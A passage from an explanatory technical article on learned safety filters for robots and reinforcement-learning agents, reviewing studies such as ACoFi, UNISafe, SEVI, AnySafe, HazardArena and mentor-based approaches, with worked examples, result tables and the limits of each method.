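Suppose αₜ starts at 0.2, so that q covers 80% of past overestimates. After four errors in a row, αₜ is 0.04 and q covers 96% of them. A fifth error brings αₜ to zero. ACoFi then makes q infinite and uses the fallback regardless of what the critic predicts. An infinite margin can't produce an error, so αₜ starts to rise and the task policy can soon act again.

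Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to drive around two obstacles and reach a goal five times. The critic had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added random disturbances to one or both. With disturbances, the safety value fell below the required level on 3.4 to 4.8 of about 600 steps per run under a filter with a fixed threshold, and on 1.7 to 2.4 under ACoFi. Every car reached all its goals. But ACoFi used the fallback more often, on 22 to 26 steps instead of 14 to 18, so a stricter fixed threshold might have brought some of the same improvement.

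A harder driving task gives better evidence for the adaptive threshold. There the fixed filter had 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000 and used the fallback on 435. ACoFi with a target of 0.4 had 44 unsafe steps and used the fallback slightly less, on 416. Lowering the target to 0.1 reduced the unsafe steps to 20. But both filters sharply reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed filter and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

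"Unsafe" in these results means that the learned safety value was too low, since Huriot and colleagues did not report collisions with the obstacles. ACoFi's feedback also relies on the learned value, so if the critic rates an obstacle as harmless both before and after an action, ACoFi records no error and does not become more cautious.

### Why a long-run average is weak protection

The theorem behind the adaptive rule says that after T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

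(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting tolerance. If α and α₁ are both 0.2 and λ is 0.05, this is 17/T. The share of errors could be as high as 37% after 100 steps, and about 22% after 1,000. The theorem needs no exchangeability, which makes it attractive for an agent whose behaviour changes. In return, it says nothing about any particular step.

A robot that drives correctly for 999 steps and off a cliff on the next has an error rate of 0.1%, far better than the target, and the rule would become more cautious only after the fall. Limiting the average error rate protects a robot when errors are small and it can make up for them later. On a slippery floor, for instance, the critic may overestimate safety slightly at every step, and ACoFi can widen its margin before the robot gets near an edge. When a gripper drops a porcelain cup, there are no earlier small errors that ACoFi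 could use to adjust.

Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft safety guarantee. They add that ACoFi only identifies when the fallback is likely to be safer than the task policy, and does not certify the fallback itself.

### Calibrating warnings from a few human stops

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) used conformal calibration to build warning systems, such as ones for drivers, with a provable bound on missed warnings. Ordinary conformal calibration sets aside examples of hazards that could have been used to train the forecaster, which is a problem when there are only a few dozen. Feldman and colleagues found a way to use the same examples for both training and calibration.

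In their method, a person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops each run as soon as it looks unsafe, and the program stores the state at that moment. A new state triggers a warning if it is close enough to a stored state. To set the threshold, the program measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others. It sorts the N distances from smallest to largest and uses the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerated miss rate. With 25 stopped runs and a tolerance of 10%, this is the 24th distance. The lowest tolerance possible with 25 runs is 1/26, or about 4%.

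To cause fewer false alarms, the program can subtract the distance to the nearest safe state before comparing. In simulated drone tests with 25 unsafe flights, this version did about as well as the best standard classifier, a random forest, and better than neural networks.

Each run ends at its first unsafe state and so supplies exactly one example, which is why the bound applies to whole runs. If the original policy becomes unsafe in a share β of runs, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. For a drone that crashes in 52% of flights, a tolerance of ε = 10% means that at most 5.2% of flights crash without a warning. Like the other bounds, this one holds on average over calibration sets. The warning may come only when the person would have stopped the run, so it is useful only if people stop runs early enough for a fallback to work. If they don't, Feldman and colleagues suggest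 moving the label a few steps earlier.

The method can also show whether two overseers disagree. The builder calibrates a warning region for each overseer and checks whether it covers the expected share of the runs the other stopped. If it doesn't, the filter can warn whenever a state is in either region.

Feldman and colleagues then tried four ways of using the calibrated examples to prevent crashes, with 50 simulated flights for each. The unmodified planner crashed in 52% of flights. It crashed in 32% when they made it treat the warning region as an obstacle, and in 30% when they penalised it for entering the region. Recovery RL's critic, trained on the same 25 failures, hardly reduced crashes (50%). The most successful version, which crashed in 14%, let the planner fly normally until its plan entered the warning region, then steered toward a previously recorded safe flight.

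The planner that had to avoid the region flew around it and crashed mostly at obstacle corners the region didn't cover. The threshold was calibrated for the original planner's crashes, so if a new planner avoids all of those, any crashes it does have are ones the calibration didn't account for. Reinforcement learning behind a filter creates the same problem, because the agent learns to avoid refusals. Switching to a fallback leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged up to the first warning, so the calibration remains valid until then.

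In another test, the team calibrated the warnings with a 5% tolerance and varied where the drone started, which changed the pillars it was likely to hit. When a quarter or half of the calibration flights started on one side of the room, the miss rate stayed close to 5%, however often the drone later started there. When no calibration flights started on that side, the miss rate rose steeply as later flights started there more often.

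## Detecting when the filter is outside its training data

The drone warnings failed when flights began on a side of the room that the calibration flights had left out. Changing the warning threshold doesn't solve this, because the forecaster's score may be meaningless in an unfamiliar situation. A classifier outputs a score for every input, but training only constrains the scores for inputs similar to the training examples. It can label a hazard unlike those examples as safe with high confidence.

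World models fail in a more misleading way. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one on images of a simulated car that had to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data didn't include the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers used the model to simulate this, the next image it predicted showed the car in a safe spot elsewhere, an error known as a hallucination. A filter trained inside this model learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

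The hallucinated image looks normal, so checking whether the predicted state is familiar doesn't detect it. In a related test where the data contained no failures, a filter that checked only the latent's familiarity labelled 44% of unsafe states as safe. Checking the latent and action together reduced this to 12%.

### Disagreement between predictors

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because there is too little training data. A robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula can't predict whether the egg will flip if its camera doesn't show how oily the spatula is, and more recordings from the same camera won't help. The part of the uncertainty that more data could remove, called epistemic uncertainty, shows when a filter is outside its training data.

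The usual way to detect when a filter is outside its training data is to measure disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Training pulls the networks toward the same answer only near the data, so their answers diverge farther away.

Suppose five networks predict a cart's stopping distance. The cart brakes at 2 m/s², and the training data cover speeds up to 2 m/s.

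| Speed | Five predictions (metres) | Average | Standard deviation | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 m/s | 1.9, 2.6, 3.1, 4.2, 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

With 3.5 metres left at 4 m/s, the cart would hit the wall, even though it seems able to stop based on the average. The standard deviation of over a metre is a reason not to rely on the average.

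Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well. At 1 m/s, the cart needs 0.5 metres to stop, but all five networks still predict about 0.25, because speed is their only input and 1 m/s is within the range they were trained on. Adding more networks wouldn't help, because they would all learn from the same dry-floor data. Even when the input does show the change, networks can share a mistake if they all learned to ignore that change from the same training examples.

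### Blockers and ensembles in unseen levels

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, ran an early test of these ideas in small grid worlds, each with one lava square and one goal. They trained agents on a limited number of layouts and then tested them on new ones. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, a standard agent sometimes walked into lava on a new one.

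Averaging the action values of nine agents reduced these catastrophes, as did adding a blocker trained on the catastrophes recorded during training. When the blocker refused an action, the agent tried its next best one, and the episode ended if the blocker refused them all. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, probably because the blocker refused some safe actions.

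The researchers then tried CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Combining five agents made no significant difference there. The researchers suspect this is because the agent lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump, whereas in the grid worlds the catastrophe came one step after the mistake.

One experiment tested whether an ensemble of five agents could tell an agent when to call for help. The warning score combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates. Including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents trained on ten levels. It helped less for catastrophes ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. The standard deviation was therefore most informative when the warning came too late to use, because one step before the lava the agent is already in the air and nobody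 can save it.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues give earlier warning by adding unfamiliar states to the failure set. Their filter, UNISafe, starts from the latent safety filter described earlier and adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks. Each takes the current latent and an action and predicts a probability distribution f for the next latent. The measure of epistemic uncertainty for five networks is

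u = H((f₁ + … + f₅)/5) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f₅))/5,

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same distribution, u is 0, however wide that distribution is. If they predict equally narrow distributions that don't overlap, u is ln 5, or about 1.6. Randomness that all the networks expect therefore cancels out.

The classifier's safety score ℓ(z) then becomes

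min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

with ε as the threshold for u and κ as a positive scaling constant. The score is negative if the latent shows a failure or if the step that led to it was too uncertain. The reachability calculation works backwards from both, so the filter can refuse an action that leads to unfamiliar territory several steps later. The fallback learns to stay where the predictions are reliable.

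Nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, so Seo and colleagues chose ε using familiar ones. For a robot playing Jenga, they held out 30 recordings and found, for each one, the value of u that 90% of its steps stayed below. They then set ε to the 28th-lowest of these 30 values. This limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as new, but not how often it treats new situations as familiar.

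In the test without recorded failures, the calibrated filter labelled 5% of unsafe states as safe and 7% of safe states as unsafe. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states labelled as safe to 57%.

UNISafe is most useful when data on failures are scarce. In another driving test, the training data contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones. The ordinary latent filter labelled 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe labelled 5% as safe. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate.

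Next, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row is for a version of UNISafe whose uncertainty measure doesn't separate randomness from lack of data.

| Filter | Failed | Safe but unfinished | Safe and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
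| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe with the simpler measure | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures but left the arm stuck far more often. With another task policy, trained by imitating safe demonstrations, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, although 28% of the UNISafe runs were unfinished.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay the actions from 50 Jenga games in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. Every replayed game had ended in a collapse, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move.

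### Measuring the error after each step

The wet floor problem appears in *When World Models Lie*, which tested several filters on a simulated car that went 1.5 times faster than usual in a slippery zone. UNISafe's ensemble had learned from data without the zone. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, which adapts its threshold to errors in the safety value. ACoFi's critic had learned from the same wrong world model and initially showed no error.

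The paper's own filter compares the world model's prediction with what happens. One step after each prediction ẑ, it computes a latent z using the new camera image and records the distance between the two. From these errors, adaptive conformal inference sets a radius r, up to a fixed maximum. Before allowing an action, the filter searches for the lowest safety value near the predicted latent:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r.

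If V̄ is too low, the fallback takes over. When predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter interferes little. In the slippery zone, prediction errors jumped, r grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. At the start of a run, r is at its maximum because there are no errors to learn from yet.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Over 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws with four filters under three conditions. All four prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best one. UNISafe did worse here, probably because old images still resemble its training data. It did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, an action that its ensemble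 flagged as unusual.

The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Its formal guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that errors exceed r on no more than about 45% of the steps in a long run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the fallback starts intervening.

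Like ACoFi, the method helps only if a smaller error precedes the catastrophe. It also can't respond to anything the encoder leaves out, such as the movable block in the maze, because the predicted latent and the one computed from the image can then match perfectly.

### Estimating uncertainty with a single critic

Running several networks before every action takes time. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, instead train a safety critic to output both a risk and an estimate of how much evidence supports it. The risk is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is one of the critic's outputs. The epistemic uncertainty is

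σ² = n/ν.

Here n is the critic's estimate of random variation, calculated from two of its other outputs, and ν works like a count of relevant observations. An action with m = −2 has a risk of 0.12. If n is 0.9, its uncertainty is 0.09 when ν is 10 and 0.9 when ν is 1. In a task where a real robot arm plugged in a USB connector, the filter refused any action with a risk of at least 0.65 or an uncertainty of at least 0.45. It would therefore accept this action when ν is 10 and refuse it when ν is 1.

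Training penalises the critic for combining a wrong estimate with a high ν. This penalty applies only to recorded actions, so it does not ensure that ν is low for actions unlike any in the data, and this has to be tested. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one area where failures happened, and the uncertainty there fell as the data increased.

They then compared several filters while the arm learned the USB task in three-hour sessions. Unsafe events included touching forbidden parts of the motherboard and pressing too hard.

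| Filter | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL-style critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

All the filters in the table used the same recovery policy, so the gain came from deciding better when to use it. Across this task and two simulated ones, using both signals led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone.

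Detection was still poor in unfamiliar conditions. With new objects on the table and different cable layouts, SEVI detected 57% of unsafe runs, compared with 82% in familiar conditions. An ensemble detected 43% and took about 8 milliseconds per decision, while SEVI took 2.6.

### Preparing for bad luck

A filter can underestimate the risk of rare bad outcomes even in situations its training data covers well. Most latent filters average the safety value over the predicted outcomes, so a rare bad outcome has little effect on the result. In the fried-egg example, Seo and Bajcsy train a second network to change the world model's predictions so that failure is as likely as possible, while the fallback learns to handle those changes.

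Without limits, this network could predict disasters that can't happen. Seo and Bajcsy therefore restrict how far it can move a prediction from the original and penalise it for producing unfamiliar latents. They set both limits using held-out recordings. This method keeps unfamiliar states out of the search for the worst case, whereas UNISafe steers the robot away from them.

They tested the new method on two simulated cars. One car's steering reversed at random, and random disturbances pushed the other off course. The table compares a filter that averages over outcomes, one that uses the worst of ten sampled outcomes, and the new method. The last column covers 1,000 filtered runs, half of which would have failed without a filter under the worst disturbances.

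| Car and filter | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering, average | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering, worst of ten | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Reversed steering, new method | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Pushed off course, average | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Pushed off course, worst of ten | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Pushed off course, new method | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

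Using the worst of ten outcomes meant fewer unsafe states were labelled as safe, but more runs failed. A filter also needs a good fallback, and the new method probably trained a better one. On a real robot arm, modelling the disturbances reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. However, this method would also fail on a wet floor if the recordings never included one.

### Exploring when everything new looks dangerous

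Reinforcement learning depends on trying new actions. If a filter blocks every unfamiliar action, the agent never collects the data that would make those actions familiar, so the filter keeps blocking them. An overcautious filter can also stall the agent within a single run. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated arm had to carry a globe past a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model, the UNISafe filter had the fewest failures, but it often classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled.

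The USB results show that a filter can block uncertain actions without holding back learning. With SEVI, the agent learned the task better than without a filter, and the filter intervened less often as the agent improved. But the agent started with 50 successful demonstrations, so it didn't have to explore much to find a solution. The filter would hold back learning more if the agent had to discover its own solution.

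One remedy is to gather varied experience where failures do little harm. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent in several environments, such as simulators, where it learned a model of what might happen and which states were catastrophic. In a new environment, the agent then avoided actions that could lead to a catastrophe, instead of avoiding everything new. It earned more reward with fewer failures than agents that used other adaptation methods, in tasks that included driving and moving objects. This works if the dangers in the new environment resemble those in the training environments.

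Seo and colleagues suggest that a builder can also use the uncertainty to decide what to record next. A person could steer the robot through the refused situations by remote control, and the builder could then retrain the world model and the ensemble with the new data. This is slower than letting the agent explore, but the person can stop the robot before something breaks.

Asking a person during the run is practical only if the robot asks rarely. Under the Jenga calibration, up to a tenth of the steps in a familiar run can exceed the threshold. At 15 steps a second, that could mean more than one question a second. The robot therefore needs a stricter condition for asking a person than for switching to its fallback.

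### When the fallback is in unfamiliar territory too

A learned fallback has its own training data, and the robot may already be outside it when the filter intervenes. Seo and colleagues warn that their filter may then act at random or make the danger worse. They propose that, when the task policy's action is unsafe, the filter also check u for the fallback's action. If that value exceeds the threshold too, the robot stops and asks for help.

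Experiments with the Jenga robot tested this by changing how the scene looked. When only the target block had a new colour, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the fallback worked normally. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot stopped.

To try to keep the recovery policy within its training data, Shithil and Liu train it to stay close to demonstrations in which people steered the robot back from near-failures, with 200 demonstrations for the USB task. But SEVI checks only the task policy's action for uncertainty. Once it switches to the recovery policy, it executes the recovery action even if the critic's training data contains little evidence about that action.

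Stopping is a safe last resort for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower, but not for a drone in the air or a fast car close to an obstacle. These machines need a simple fallback that doesn't depend on learned predictions, such as a slow descent or full braking, and the filter has to switch to it early enough for it to work.

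## Guarding against kinds of catastrophe nobody labelled

A robot arm has tidied the same kitchen counter hundreds of times behind a filter that learned to prevent collisions. One day it puts a wet cloth down on a live extension socket. The cloth and the socket appear in most of the recordings, and the world model correctly predicts where the cloth will land, so methods that detect unfamiliar inputs give no warning. The filter accepts the action because nothing collides and water on a socket was never labelled as a failure.

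Conformal calibration can't correct for unlabelled kinds of catastrophe, because it sets the filter's threshold from labelled hazards. Suppose a robot's labelled hazards are all collisions, but a tenth of the hazards it meets are electrical and the rest are collisions. If the filter misses every electrical hazard and 2% of collisions, its true miss rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2%, or 11.8%, but a test on labelled hazards still gives 2%.

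A stricter threshold doesn't help either. The score reflects how close the arm comes to a collision, so putting the cloth on the socket scores about the same as putting it on the bare counter. Any threshold that refuses one also refuses the other. The builder had labels for the movable block that the calibrated maze filter ignored, but has none for this hazard, so the judgement that the cloth on the socket is dangerous has to come from another source.

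### Showing the filter a picture of what to avoid

The simplest source of information about an unlabelled catastrophe is a person who notices the danger after the filter is built. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) developed a latent safety filter that takes a picture of an unwanted outcome and avoids that outcome without retraining.

The filter encodes the picture as a latent z_c. A small network P, the projector, then extracts the features that matter for failure. A state with latent z counts as a failure if

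sim(P(z), P(z_c)) ≥ τ.

Here sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two sets of features match. The builder sets τ by conformal calibration, using pairs of images that people or a program have labelled as similar. A reachability critic and a fallback policy receive z_c as an extra input. Their training procedure draws random images from the recordings and treats each one as the failure to avoid.

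The team tested this on a simulated car, using 50 pictures that each showed the car in a place it had to avoid. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary latent filter built for one fixed place. The last column shows how often the fallback kept the car safe across 250 starting states from which it was possible to stay safe.

| Filter | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Fallback succeeded |
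|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 4.1% | 2.9% | 91% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92% |
| AnySafe limited to nine typical pictures | 22.1% | 8.8% | 90% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 84% |

The filter with a changeable constraint labelled twice as large a share of unsafe states safe as the fixed filter did, though the fixed filter only had to handle one place. The calibration also let the team choose how much distance the car kept. When they labelled images as similar up to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres apart, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

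In a test with a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, the picture showed chocolates in a forbidden area. The filter let a person sweep freely with the arm elsewhere and intervened when the chocolates came close to that area.

These results depend heavily on what the projector preserves. In both experiments, the team trained it on positions alone. Given a picture of a wet cloth on a socket, such a filter would learn to keep the cloth away from that spot, even when dry, but would allow a wet cloth on another socket. For the filter to avoid wet cloths on sockets in general, the projector would need training labels for wetness and for sockets, so the builder would have to anticipate which features might matter. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the picture resembles images the world model was trained on.

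### Asking a model with general knowledge

People can only provide pictures of dangers they have thought of. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, has already learned from text and pictures that water is dangerous near a live socket. A filter could use a world model to generate an image of an action's outcome, then ask the vision-language model whether the outcome is harmful.

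Most of the evidence comes from studies of easier or different questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a collection of datasets for testing whether models can judge what a robot should do. The best alignment rate was 84.3%, for a model that followed written rules generated from data, and rules written by people did worse. That rate doesn't separate misses from false refusals, and the models only judged scenarios, which no robot carried out.

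*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to decide when to stop a simulated robot arm. It paired each dangerous task, such as pushing an object into a power socket, with harmless ones that need nearly the same movements, such as pushing it into a slot. The arm's policies, which turned camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, got better at the dangerous tasks even when trained only on the harmless ones. A real arm trained this way completed 46% of the harmless tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones, so it had learned almost nothing about avoiding danger.

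The team then had the model Qwen3-VL-32B check the scene and the instruction at the start of each task and about every 20 steps afterwards. If the model classified the task as unsafe, the arm held still.

| Kind of hazard | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 0% | 5% |
| Fire | 0% | 33% |
| Privacy | 0% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 7% | 22% |
| Food contamination | 25% | 0% |
| Chemical | 27% | 13% |
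| Damage to or loss of property | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 23% | 10% |

This model would probably have caught the wet cloth, since it missed none of the electrical hazards. But it missed every property hazard, a category that includes throwing a ring in the bin. That movement is ordinary in tidying and harmful only because the ring is valuable to its owner. Using a vision-language model therefore replaces gaps in the builder's labels with gaps in what the model detects, which are just as hard to find without testing.

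The instruction mattered more than the picture. The model missed 8% of hazards when given only the text and 76% when given only the images. A filter that works from predicted images might miss fewer hazards than the model did with images alone, because it would see the ring already in the bin, whereas the model in this test saw only the current scene. But an instruction such as "tidy the counter" gives no hint of danger. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) notes that monitors for language models mostly catch requests whose harm is explicit.

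Vision-language models are also too slow to check every action of a fast robot. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) have the model assess the task before the robot moves. The model first rejects tasks that could end in irreversible harm. For the rest, it lists pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the arrangements to avoid, such as a cup of water above a laptop. A depth camera locates the objects, and the system marks the dangerous regions in 3D. An ordinary obstacle-avoidance controller can then steer around those regions at full speed. The method would keep a wet cloth away from a socket, provided the model lists that pair.

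### Letting a mentor act

An agent can also avoid a catastrophe that its builder did not foresee and no model predicted, by handing control to a mentor before it does anything new. This differs from having an overseer block bad actions, because a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in an agent even if they would never carry it out themselves (Cohen and Hutter, 2020, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*). For example, a mentor who always hangs wet cloths over the sink keeps a robot from hanging them above a socket, even if the mentor has never thought about that danger.

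Their agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

π = argmax over π of [min over ν in M of V(π, ν)].

M is the set of models it has taken, and V is the reward it expects from policy π if model ν is true.

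Suppose the agent has three models with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and only the third predicts that a wet cloth on a socket ends all future reward. With β = 0.95, the agent needs only the first two models, which total 97%, so it ignores the danger. With β = 0.98, it must include the third, so it avoids the socket.

The proof extends this to any event E that has never happened. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Experience can't rule this model out, because until E happens its predictions are as good as those of the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always includes it and gives any plan that causes E a worst-case value of zero. It then chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at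 most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster after E. Nobody has to define E or recognise it as bad. However, if w is one in a million, keeping the bound below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true one, and that a program could detect E within set limits on time and memory. It doesn't cover catastrophes the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they don't show how many questions this takes. They describe the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

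### How many questions it takes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives a simpler rule. When the agent's policy proposes action a in state s, the agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose a, and asks for help if that state is further from s than a set radius. Even in an ordinary kitchen, the agent would therefore ask before putting a wet cloth on a socket, unless the mentor had done so in a similar state.

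The agent learns only what the mentor did, not which actions were dangerous. The guarantee therefore covers every kind of catastrophe, as long as the mentor's choice in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The agent must also know a learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's. Without such a class, the states may divide into many small sections, and either of two actions could be the safe one in each. An agent that asks the mentor in one section learns nothing about the others, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

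For agents that also have a task to do, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* bounds the number of questions over T steps by a quantity that grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of state dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take up to 100,000 questions with two dimensions and about 530,000 with ten. A robot that acts 15 times a second completes a million steps in under 19 hours, so with ten dimensions it could ask about eight questions a second. Starting from recorded data could reduce this considerably, but the authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between states, and if wet and dry cloths look alike to the agent, it may not ask.

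Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found a similar problem in the platform game CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained with the coin always at the right end of the level may run there even when the coin is elsewhere. Asking a mentor for help consistently improved the agents' performance. But when agents decided whether to ask based on their internal state, they asked only after they had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

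### Keeping to reversible or well-tried actions

If no mentor is available during operation, the builder can restrict the agent to actions the mentor has already taken. In a small, unchanging environment, the agent can copy what the mentor did in the same state. But real states hardly ever repeat exactly, and an action that was safe for the mentor may be dangerous when conditions change. For example, the mentor may have put a wet cloth on the socket when the power was off, and the agent might do the same when it is on. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything the mentor would never do, but achieving this takes as much computation as their main result.

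Restricting the agent to reversible actions would allow it to try more. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 to learn reversibility from the order of events. If recordings always show a full bag of sweets before a spilled one, the agent can infer without any label that a spill is permanent. This method would flag harmless changes, such as cracking an egg into a pan. It could also miss the socket, because a robot can always pick a cloth up again and the recordings may contain no short circuit.

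*SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system that moves a robot back to a recoverable state when it predicts an imminent hazard, then lets the policy try again. This avoids leaving the robot stuck, but it depends on predicting the hazard, and moving the arm back doesn't undo effects such as spilled water. Reversibility is probably more useful for deciding when the robot should ask for help. The robot could act freely while its actions are easy to undo, and consult a person or a vision-language model before taking any that aren't.

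### Withholding a category as a test

A builder can estimate how a filter will handle unlabelled failures by pretending not to know about one kind. For a filter trained on collisions, spills and burns, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the spill labels from the training and calibration data, but keep the recordings, with the spills now marked as safe.
2. Train and calibrate the filter as usual.
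3. Give it actions that lead to spills and count how many it accepts.
4. Give it similar actions that don't lead to spills and count how many of those it accepts.
5. Repeat the test with collisions and then burns as the withheld category.

The fourth step shows whether the filter recognises the danger or just rejects many actions. If it accepts 80% of the spills and 82% of the similar safe actions, it hardly distinguishes them. Keeping the recordings also matters, because without them spills would be unfamiliar, and the test would partly measure how well the filter detects unfamiliar inputs. Seo and colleagues left all failures out of the data in their driving test, so it partly measured this too.

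None of the studies described above ran the full test. Agrawal and colleagues came closest. They trained three ordinary latent filters, each to keep chocolates out of a different area of the table. They then replayed a run that swept the chocolates through all three areas, and checked the filters' safety values for a new forbidden area between two of them. None of the three filters rated the new area as unsafe, but AnySafe did once it was given a picture of it. This was a single run, and the withheld failure differed from the labelled ones only in its location. A different kind of failure would probably be even harder to recognise, such as a spill for a filter trained on collisions.

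*HazardArena* has seven kinds of hazard with matched harmless tasks, so it would suit a larger version of the test. Chen, Gao and colleagues also trained robot policies on examples of refusing dangerous tasks, after which the real arm completed 0.4% of such tasks, down from 40%. Repeating this training with each kind of hazard left out in turn would show whether the policies had learned to recognise danger or only the listed examples. Builders should report the result for each omitted kind as well as the average.

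## Training and running an agent behind the filter

When a filter replaces an action the agent proposed, the agent learns from the result of an action it didn't choose. The builder has to decide which of the two actions to record in the training data, whether to reduce the agent's reward when the filter rejects a proposal, and whether to use the filter during training or only afterwards.

### Recording a refused step

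Suppose the parcel robot is again 0.65 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 1 metre per second. The agent proposes full acceleration, but the filter overrides this and brakes. Before this step, the agent's estimates of its total future reward were 12 for accelerating, 10 for holding its speed and 8 for braking. The estimate for accelerating is too high because accelerating usually brings a high reward in the middle of the room. After braking, the robot receives a total reward of 8.

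The table shows the agent's new estimates under three ways of recording this step, assuming that it fully adopts the recorded result.

| Record | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking earned 8" | 12 | 10 | 8 | Accelerate |
| "Accelerating earned 8" | 8 | 10 | 8 | Hold speed |
| "Accelerating earned 8, minus a penalty of 3" | 5 | 10 | 8 | Hold speed |

The first record is accurate, but it doesn't correct the agent's mistaken estimate for accelerating. Later records don't correct it either, because the filter never lets the robot accelerate here, so the agent keeps proposing this hazardous action. This may be why Recovery RL needed to credit outcomes to the proposed action.

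Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, because they learn only from the current policy's own actions. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other controllers' actions, so they can store either the proposed action or the filtered one.

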